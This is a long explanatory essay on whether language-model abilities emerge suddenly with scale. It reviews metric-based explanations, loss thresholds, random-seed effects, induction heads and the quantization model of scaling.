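The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training on next-token prediction, and suggested trying a network that reads in both directions. Google then scored above chance with PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, by increasing its size from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. This is the best case in the collection for unpredictability, because GPT-3's own developers drew the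 wrong conclusion from its flat results. But the two PaLM models differ almost ninefold in size, so nobody can tell how sharp the rise was.

The sizes in the table are specific to particular model families. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored better than random guessing, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models that were each more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training text and a more suitable design.

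### Breakthroughness and linearity

The BIG-bench team proposed two numbers to describe how a family's scores rise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out the formulas. Both start with the scores in order of model size, and both divide the overall gain, I, by the typical step from one model to the next:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

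I is the best score minus the worst, negated if the best score came from the smaller of the two models. A single large jump raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so it lowers linearity and leaves breakthroughness high.

Suppose six models score 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Each step is 10 points and the overall gain is 50, so linearity and breakthroughness are both 5. If the scores are instead 10%, 11%, 12%, 11%, 12% and 60%, the gain is still 50 points, but linearity falls to 2.3 and breakthroughness rises to 50.

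Breakthroughness is a crude measure. It does not account for differences in model size, so a jump counts the same whether the larger model is twice or twenty times the size of the smaller one. It also becomes very large when the weaker models' scores barely differ, which is likely on a test with few questions. If the first five models in the second example had all scored exactly 10%, breakthroughness would have been infinite.

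*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists detecting figures of speech among the tasks with high breakthroughness. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) left that task out of their experiments in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* because it had too few questions and the scores varied too much.

### How gradual progress can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the scoring. They suppose that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

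loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a constant and α is negative. By the definition of loss, the probability the model gives to the right token is

p = e^(−loss)

and it rises smoothly too. Many tests, however, give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has k tokens and the model's errors are independent of one another, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^k. The table shows the effect for ten tokens.

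| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The value in the last column, k(1 − p), improves more between the first two rows than between the last two, but most of the improvement in the all-or-nothing score comes at the end.

Short tests make these jumps look more sudden. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, which would make it look the same as a model without the ability.

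Schaeffer and colleagues extend the argument to multiple-choice tests, where a model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. A model can raise the right option's probability from 5% to 30% and still get no credit because another option has 35%. This part of the argument seems weaker to me than the part about long answers, because a benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions. If models start to get different questions right at different sizes, the average still rises smoothly. It jumps only if they start to get many questions right at about the same size.

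The derivation's opening assumption, that loss on one task's answers falls smoothly, is also open to doubt. Du and colleagues point out that scaling laws describe average loss instead, and the single tokens that Chang and colleagues tracked show that the two can behave differently. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that errors aren't really independent, though they say the approximation fits the published jumps well enough.

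### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long and only exact answers counted, the scores showed the familiar jump.

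The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. On this measure the models improved steadily with size.

They also kept the exact-answer rule and wrote many more test questions. All four models did better than chance, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor for each extra digit, as p^k predicts. I find this the more convincing of the two results because it doesn't depend on a new metric. The smaller models could do arithmetic weakly, but earlier tests had too few questions to detect it.

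The evidence that progress was smooth is weaker. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and many different curves could pass through four rising points. Partial credit can also reward a model that lacks the ability being tested. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without having learned to carry.

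### Which metrics show jumps

BIG-bench recorded results under 39 preferred metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues used breakthroughness as a rough filter and found possible jumps under at most five of these metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, they found that more than 92% of the jumps appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

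That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The researchers' better argument is that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the other scores didn't jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric creates the jumps, using LaMDA's public answers. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

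"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises the possibility that some jumps are due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics and around ten model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper says a million), and a few would show a jump by chance.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any:

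- Networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the share of successes jumped.
- Transformers that classify handwritten characters improved gradually. When a success required several characters in a row to be right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.
- A small network for reading handwritten digits gave the same result when it had to get a whole set of digits right.

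These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump. They can't tell us whether it did so in any particular language model.

The paper states that its findings do not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and that some earlier claims of such abilities appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The experiments support only the paper's narrower claim.

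### Tasks that stay at chance on continuous metrics

Du and colleagues offer the most direct evidence against the metric explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted the scores against loss instead of size or computation. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

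On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models have only once their loss is low enough.

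They then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement has nothing to do with knowing the answers. For one question the score is

Brier score = Σ (y − ŷ)²

summed over the options, where ŷ is the probability the model gave an option and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the model has stopped being overconfident, and the models went below 0.75 only after the threshold.

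Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LaMDA and conclude that only its largest model did better than chance on the four re-scored tasks. This would undermine much of the re-scoring, but it depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score.

A similar problem affects the probability of the right answer when the options are words. A model may learn that a question about Australia's capital should be answered with a city name. "Canberra" and "Sydney" then both become more probable, and the loss on the right answer falls although the model can't tell which is right. The metric can therefore improve smoothly because it measures an easier ability. Wei and colleagues saw this in LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks, where loss fell for both right and wrong options, and the two losses diverged only at about the model size where accuracy rose.

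So the metric explanation doesn't cover every case. But Du and colleagues found a delay more than a jump. They describe the scores as climbing gradually after the threshold, and loss falls slowly late in training, so the climb may take a lot of text. They also used continuous metrics on only two of the four late benchmarks. GSM8K gives credit for the final answer to a problem with several steps, which is the kind of scoring that p^k describes.

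Another possibility is that the models had been gaining knowledge all along but learned late how to answer exam questions in the required format. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, count against this because they improved from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU is simply harder, since it needs broader knowledge.

The loss threshold of 2.2 would not help another developer much. Loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so the figure doesn't carry over to other models. The study also doesn't explain why the threshold is 2.2, or how anyone could have predicted it from models that had not yet reached it.

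### Finding the jump in advance

Wei replied to the metric objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the score they care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He contrasted GPT-4's loss on some tests, which OpenAI could predict from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, with abilities that nobody could predict even from models trained with half the computation.

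He also argues that some jumps still appear when the metric changes. In one BIG-bench task, a model must convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet. LaMDA's loss on this task has a large kink at about the model size where its score rises, even though loss reflects every improvement in probability. Wei and colleagues had also scored three tasks with metrics that give credit for partly correct text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and found the jump at the same scale each time.

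The second point is weaker than it looks because, in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE scores changed sharply when the error rate per token changed a little. A jump in these scores may therefore still come from the metric. The kink in the loss is harder to explain this way.

Measuring more often makes some jumps disappear, at least within a training run. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed accuracy on BIG-bench tasks through training. On tasks where finished models improved suddenly with size, accuracy rose smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint, although individual curves fluctuated a lot. The paper still describes the curve for a specific task as difficult to predict.

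Wei is right about what the re-scoring achieved. Schaeffer and colleagues explained a jump in answers they already had. They did not take the three smaller GPT-3 models and predict what the largest would score. But their formula suggests how someone might try. A researcher could measure p on the small models with a long enough test, extend its curve to the larger size, and raise the result to the power k. This would work only if p itself rises smoothly for that task, and the phonetic alphabet task is a reminder that it may not. (Several teams have since built forecasting methods on ideas like this one.)

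### When only complete success counts

Another reply is that the jump was not an illusion, even though the underlying progress was gradual. Wei writes that if you ask a chatbot for 15 + 23, you want 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful.

Computer scientist Boaz Barak's essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, published on Windows on Theory, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises steeply. Barak argues that reasoning tasks are often like this because every step must succeed, and one wrong step can cause errors in later ones.

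The same applies to many dangerous tasks. If breaking into a computer system takes ten steps in a row, a model that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts, and one that completes each step 95% of the time succeeds in 60%. A tester who cares about break-ins has good reason to report the success rate for the whole task.

But the right score to care about can still be predictable. A tester who knew the ten steps and could measure each one would be able to predict the rise. Barak's stronger point is that we often don't know how to divide a complex task into predictable parts before some model has solved it. In that case, even if we know what a larger model's loss will be, we can't tell from it which new tasks the model will solve.

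The average success rate across steps doesn't reliably predict success on the whole task either. Suppose a model completes nine steps 99% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. Its average is about 90%, so p^k would predict success in 33% of attempts, but the real figure is under 5%. If the next model raises the weak step to 95%, the success rate jumps to 87%, while the average rises by only nine points.

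The formula also assumes that a mistake is final. If a model can notice a failed step and try it once more, an 80% chance of completing each step rises to 96%, and the chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 11% to 66%, with no change in the model's parameters. A developer could therefore cause a sudden jump by adding a tool for checking work.

For some dangers, all-or-nothing scores understate the risk when a model rarely succeeds. A model that breaks into a system once in a thousand attempts would score zero on most tests, but an attacker who can make a thousand attempts would have a better than 60% chance of at least one success. The low success rates that Schaeffer and colleagues found with longer tests are therefore important for judging such dangers.

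### Solved examples and instructions

Nearly all the scores that Wei and colleagues collected came from prompts with solved examples. Researchers call a model's use of such examples in-context learning. The prevalence of these prompts suggests that larger models gained a general skill at working out a task from its prompt, rather than dozens of separate abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a version of this view, which simply equates emergent abilities with in-context learning, as a tacit consensus in the media.

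Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only much larger ones, with 68 billion. Asking a model to write out its reasoning also helped only above a certain size. But these thresholds proved easy to move. Another team soon got instruction-following from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. For reasoning on math word problems, Wei and colleagues' paper puts the threshold at about 10²³ operations, while Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei and his coauthor Rishi Bommasani, puts it at 10²².

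This view can't explain everything. If one general skill had appeared at one size, scores on many tests should have risen together. But GPT-3 began adding three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters and four-digit numbers only at 175 billion, even though a model can work out the task equally well from either kind of example. Harder tasks may need more of the general skill, but then a forecaster can't predict from the skill alone which task models will learn next.

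On this view, the event to watch for in safety work is a model learning to follow prompts, or a developer fine-tuning it to do so. Many abilities that had grown slowly could then become usable at once, as conversation seems to after fine-tuning.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The dispute is unresolved. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work of Schaeffer and colleagues had fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and papers still cite both positions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) repeats the contrast between predictable loss and surprising abilities, using a BIG-bench arithmetic task as its example. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes its results on questions that require combining several facts as consistent with a phase transition, but it tested too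 few models to be sure.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* comes closest to settling the dispute. It accepts that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but holds that others remain, including some that show up as differences between training runs with different random seeds. It also describes how an overall score can hide considerable changes in a model. As models grow, their results on questions of different difficulty can move in opposite directions and cancel out, so the score looks stagnant.

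The survey, like Krakauer and colleagues, calls for evidence from inside the network instead of more benchmark curves. One proposed test is whether interfering with an internal mechanism changes what the model does. Researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

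## What changes inside a model when an ability appears, and the part played by chance

Researchers have traced only a few abilities, most of them simple, to changes inside the network. The best understood is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. It can appear abruptly, and in small models the random seed may determine whether it appears at all.

### How an induction head works

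Suppose a model has read "7 2 9 4 7 2" and must predict the next token. The string seems to be repeating, and "9" followed "2" last time, so "9" is a good guess. The attention head that makes this guess is an induction head, and it depends on another head in an earlier layer. (A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer adds information to the vector that the model keeps for each token.)

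An attention head picks out earlier tokens by comparing their vectors with the current one. At first, the vector for "9" contains nothing about its neighbors, so a head can't find it by searching for whatever came after "2". The two heads solve this problem in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's vector. The vector for "9" now records that "2" came before it.
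2. In a later layer, the induction head takes the final "2" and searches for a vector that records a preceding "2". It finds the one for "9".
3. The induction head copies "9" forward, which makes "9" more probable as the next token.

This mechanism works for any tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in the training text. It normally takes at least two layers, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

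### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed the training of 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic, the largest with 13 billion parameters. To see how much a model gained from context, they measured how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. With a difference of 0.4, a model typically gives the right 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the right 50th token.

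Induction heads formed during the same period. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss, which is unusual because it is an average over so many tokens. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

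There is good evidence that induction heads caused the change in small models. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form them, never went through it. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models went through the change too, and deeper models did so earlier. Switching off the induction heads in small models also removed much of the benefit of context. The researchers didn't try this on large models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as the change. Other kinds of attention head may also have formed then and contributed to the change.

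The evidence that the change is sudden is also stronger for small models. Their checkpoints were about 50 million tokens apart, so about 50 fall within the period of change. But that period is a quarter of their 10-billion-token runs, so the change was far from instant. In the large models, the period was only 1% to 2% of the run, but the researchers saved a checkpoint only each time the number of training steps doubled, so about one falls within it.

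*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives a cleaner example from a controlled experiment, in which a small transformer had to choose the right label from two in its prompt. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed. It could also handle items and labels it hadn't seen in training, so it had learned a general procedure.

### Attention to grammar

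In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023; not the Chen and colleagues who tested Pythia's conversations) found an abrupt change connected with grammar. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, three times, each with a different random seed. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in one type of grammatical link, such as the link between a verb and its object ("builds" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests") or between an adjective and its noun ("ugly" and "nests"). The researchers measured how well the heads' strongest connections matched the grammatical links marked in a collection of newspaper articles.

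The match improved abruptly at about the same point in all three runs, as the loss began to fall steeply. The match then leveled off while the loss kept falling, and scores on BLiMP, the grammar test, began to rise sharply. The whole drop in loss took 20,000 to 30,000 training steps, or roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens at the researchers' batch size. The same abrupt changes appeared with continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

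To test whether this attention was necessary, they trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ (lambda) discourages the attention, and a negative one encourages it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP |
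|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models need this attention to handle complex grammar. Their results support a weaker claim. Guessing scores 50% on BLiMP, and models without this attention still scored 17 points above that, compared with the usual 24. Encouraging the attention didn't improve the models' grammar, and it made their predictions much worse. An interpretable attention pattern may therefore accompany an ability without accounting for all of it.

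When the researchers discouraged this kind of attention only briefly, the models developed it afterward, and sooner than usual. If they kept discouraging it well past about 6,000 steps, the sudden rise never came, even after they stopped. By then the models had found another way to improve their predictions, which seems to have kept this attention from developing.

### Grokking

Grokking is another kind of sudden change that people often confuse with these. A network that groks first fits its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. For example, it might get every sum in its training set right early on, but fail new sums for thousands of steps before it starts to solve them.

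*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes grokking from "abrupt learning", in which the training loss itself falls suddenly. The changes in BERT and in Olsson and colleagues' models were abrupt learning. Anyone monitoring a run can sometimes see abrupt learning in the training loss, whereas grokking happens after that loss has leveled off.

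Grokking requires a training set that the network can fit almost completely. Pretraining data rarely meets this condition, since models usually see each passage only once or a few times. Grokking may be a greater concern in fine-tuning, where a model can train on a small set of examples many times.

### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most of the benchmark jumps in the dispute over emergence were measured with only one training run at each model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a Harvard team trained small transformers to add, using 200 random seeds at each size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote each answer from the last digit backward, as people do on paper, with markers to help line up the digits. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

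At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high, and larger models were more likely to land in the high one. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% rose much more gradually. By choosing different random seeds, the team could plot either a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same experiment.

Even across all 200 seeds, highly successful runs first appeared suddenly, when the models reached three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads per layer. The researchers take this as the minimum size for the task. Most runs succeeded only in much larger models, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

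The team also checked whether exact-answer scoring had created the clusters. They replaced it with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes continuously, and still found two clusters.

On a counting task with 250 random seeds per model size, the average score fell over part of the range of sizes as the models got wider, then recovered. Fewer runs succeeded in that part of the range, but those that did kept getting better.

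### How a steadily rising chance produces a jump

Suppose a successful training run scores 90% on a test, a failed run scores 10%, and the chance of success rises by 15 percentage points with each increase in model size. Two developers each train one model at every size.

| Model | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Developer A's score | Developer B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
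| 2 | 20% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 38% | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 65% | 62% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 80% | 74% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises by 12 points with each increase in size. Developer A sees no progress through three models and then a jump of 80 points. Developer B sees the ability appear, disappear and reappear. Neither can see that the chance of a model gaining the ability was rising steadily, because each has only one result per size.

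Like Developer A, 49% of developers would see their first three models fail (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.65), and the fourth would still have an even chance of success.

If chance were the whole explanation, reversals like Developer B's should also be common. With these numbers, 57% of developers would see at least one larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded. The Harvard team points out that some published benchmark curves rise and fall like this. If the curve jumped once and stayed high in every repeated series, that would suggest a real threshold.

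Using the same seed for every model doesn't remove the problem. The seed determines a list of random numbers, but those numbers fill a different arrangement of parameters in a larger network, so the models' starting points have nothing meaningful in common.

Several runs at each model size would help, but ruling out an ability takes many. If ten runs all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 26%, since ten failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time.

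### Two clusters in a real language model

Pretraining a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the Harvard team instead used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture and tested the models on other MMLU questions.

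When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near 0%. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so a model scoring near 0% wasn't giving valid answers. The jump therefore came largely from models learning the answer format, though those that scored well above 25% had also recovered some of their knowledge.

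At 10%, the models' loss on the MMLU answers also formed clusters. According to a statistical test, the probability of seeing such a pattern if the losses really had a single peak was below one in a thousand. Among the models trained on 5%, the loss formed clusters that were not visible in the accuracy scores. But the ordinary training loss had one smooth peak across the 80 runs.

These runs were less independent than 80 full pretraining runs would be, because all 80 models started with the same knowledge in the layers below. They also had to relearn a skill that the original model already had. The experiment therefore shows that chance can decide whether a damaged model recovers an ability, but not that it can decide whether a model learns one for the first time.

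The team also tried a version with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 10% mixture, all its scores were near the guessing level or above it, which the researchers attribute to its size. But they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two, so the extra training may account for some of the difference.

Their experiment on forming questions did train models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. Like most questions that children hear, the example questions in training fitted both the English rule and a cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, but other training sentences gave hints about which was right. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Extra capacity made six-layer models more consistent. Most scored 100%, but a few scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

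### When Pythia learned to copy

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same randomness during ordinary pretraining. They used the ten runs available at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In their copying task, the prompt gives a string of numbers and then repeats it without the last number, which the model must supply. They counted the ability as present from the first checkpoint in each run where the right number was the most probable next token.

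All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never learned the task. The successful runs learned it at different points throughout training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

A companion article, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), describes one run of the 410-million-parameter model. The probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump between neighboring ones takes at most 0.7% of the run and is abrupt even on a linear axis. The article also reports that runs of the same size reached similar training losses but differed greatly in ability, so the loss couldn't have shown which runs had learned to copy.

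To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt, then replaced one attention head's pattern (how much weight it gave to each earlier token) in the earlier checkpoint with the same head's pattern from the later one. They left the earlier checkpoint's parameters unchanged and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They tested every head this way, ranked the heads by how much they helped, and then substituted the patterns of up to 16 of the most helpful heads together.

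With these patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint closed most of the gap. In the copying task, one of the helpful heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the number that the model should copy, much like the two heads that carry out induction. Just before the jump, both heads had spread their attention almost evenly across the prompt.

This is stronger evidence than seeing an attention pattern and an ability appear together. It suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information but didn't select it. It doesn't show that the earlier checkpoint had the ability, because the later checkpoint selected that information for it on the same prompt. A developer also couldn't use the method to predict the ability, since it requires a checkpoint that already has it.

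The researchers saw similar jumps on three other tasks: finishing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The last was the hardest, and most models around the size of the smallest GPT-2 couldn't do it.

Each of these results comes from a single prompt. Models became able to solve different prompts for the same task at different times, although the largest models used many of the same heads for them. The average score on a benchmark with hundreds of prompts might therefore rise gradually. There is good evidence that the change is sudden for one prompt, but weaker evidence that it is sudden for a whole ability.

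The scattered dates also seem to conflict with earlier evidence that models with different seeds learn a given token at about the same time. The likely explanation is that the earlier studies followed tokens in ordinary text, which contains many examples of common patterns but seldom requires copying a long string of numbers. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to repeat a word, which is useful far more often, appeared early even in small models.

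### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for every prediction in ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues invented two tasks for which they did know it.

In the first, a model reads a row of random zeros and ones and must produce a second row of the same length. Each output digit depends on a fixed selection of input digits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model has to discover which input digits to use. With 16 digits in a row and three in each selection, a one-layer model learned the output digits one at a time. The loss on each digit stayed flat for a long time, then suddenly fell. At the drop the researchers examined most closely, two attention heads had just focused on the right positions. Models trained from different random seeds learned the digits in different orders.

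Selections of about half the digits were hardest to learn. There are 560 ways to choose three digits from 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight from 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32. In rows of 32 digits, the models learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each selection contained only one digit or all of them. The companion article suggests that training works like a search through the possible patterns, which would explain why long periods without visible progress end abruptly.

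The second task used rows of colored cells, where each new cell depends on three neighboring cells in the row before. The pattern is simple, but the models took longer to find it as the rows got longer. With 512 cells per row, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. Longer rows also meant fewer examples in each batch, which may have added to the difficulty. Changing the number of rules or colors usually made little difference to how long the models were stuck.

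The researchers then raised the attention scores for the right positions in both tasks. The models began to learn almost immediately, and on the colored cells they were stuck for only about 100 steps, regardless of row length. This shows that finding where to attend had caused most of the delay.

There is a similar theoretical result for induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that, in a minimal model, the training time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length takes about four times as much training.

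More attention heads helped on both invented tasks, possibly because each head is another chance to find the pattern. That could explain why larger Pythia models learned to copy earlier and more reliably. But size alone doesn't guarantee success, since models with eight or twelve layers failed on the first task while a one-layer model succeeded. A different kind of network, MLP-Mixer, learned that task about ten times faster than the transformer.

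### From small models to large ones

The experiments with many seeds used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, or at most 410 million when they trained language models from scratch on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters but trained each only once. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

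The specific points in training at which abilities appeared probably won't carry over to other models. In a small follow-up, Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models on web text, because the original Pythia data was no longer available. None had learned the copying task after 10 billion tokens. Models trained first on artificial strings or patterns of cells tended to learn to repeat a word earlier than the others, though there were only four seeds.

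Chance may matter less for a given task as models grow. It mattered less for copying once Pythia reached 160 million parameters, but most runs at that size still produced models that couldn't work out who receives something. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, a new model will reliably have the abilities that its predecessors had only sometimes, and chance will mainly affect its newest abilities, which are also the ones safety testers know least about.

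The role of chance is less clear for an ability like breaking into computer systems. The copying task has one right answer and depends on a few attention heads, while a break-in takes many skills and can often be done in more than one way. A model that lacked one attention pattern might find another route, or it might fail at a step that every route requires. To learn how much such an ability depends on the seed, researchers would have to find the mechanisms behind it and repeat the training of a model large enough to have it, using different seeds.

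## Theories of why smooth overall progress can contain sudden steps

A model's average loss falls smoothly during training, yet some of its abilities appear between one checkpoint and the next. Researchers have proposed several theories of how both can happen. The theories differ on when an ability should appear, but researchers have tested most of them mainly on artificial tasks.

### Many small steps in one smooth curve

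Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. In the simplest version, every prediction depends on exactly one skill, and predictions need the k-th most common skill with frequency

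p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. A few skills are needed constantly, and a great many hardly ever.

Let the loss on a prediction be b if the model lacks the skill it needs, and a lower value, a, if the model has it. After the model has learned n skills, its average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a missing skill. For large n it is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n onward, which is proportional to n^−α. Therefore

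L_n − a ∝ n^−α

The loss follows the same kind of smooth curve as the scaling law, even though each skill is learned either completely or not at all. If α is 0.5, going from 100 learned skills to 10,000 cuts the removable loss tenfold.

To account for the amount of training text, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs the same number of examples, τ (tau), to learn each skill. A text with D examples contains about D × p_n uses of skill n, so the last skill the model learns is the one for which D × p_n = τ. This n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the removable loss is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). The table shows the result when α is 0.5.

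| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Use of the latest skill | Training text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 1 prediction in 2,600 | 1 unit |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1 in 83,000 | 32 units |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1 in 2.6 million | 1,000 units |

The third column shows why the steps aren't visible in the average. When the model learns its 10,000th skill, its loss changes on one prediction in 2.6 million.

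On this theory, when a model learns a skill depends only on how often the training text requires it, and a skill that is half as common takes twice as much text to learn. This fits Chang and Bergen's finding that word frequency explained over 90% of the variation in when models learned individual words. The theory also explains why scores jump on benchmarks that depend on one skill, or on several of similar frequency, and rise gradually on benchmarks whose skills differ widely in frequency.

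### How well the theory fits real models

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data designed to fit its assumptions. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some far more common than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss followed a smooth curve. The theory predicts that a puzzle 100 times rarer than another takes 100 times as many training steps to learn, but the fitted trend implies only about 42 times as many.

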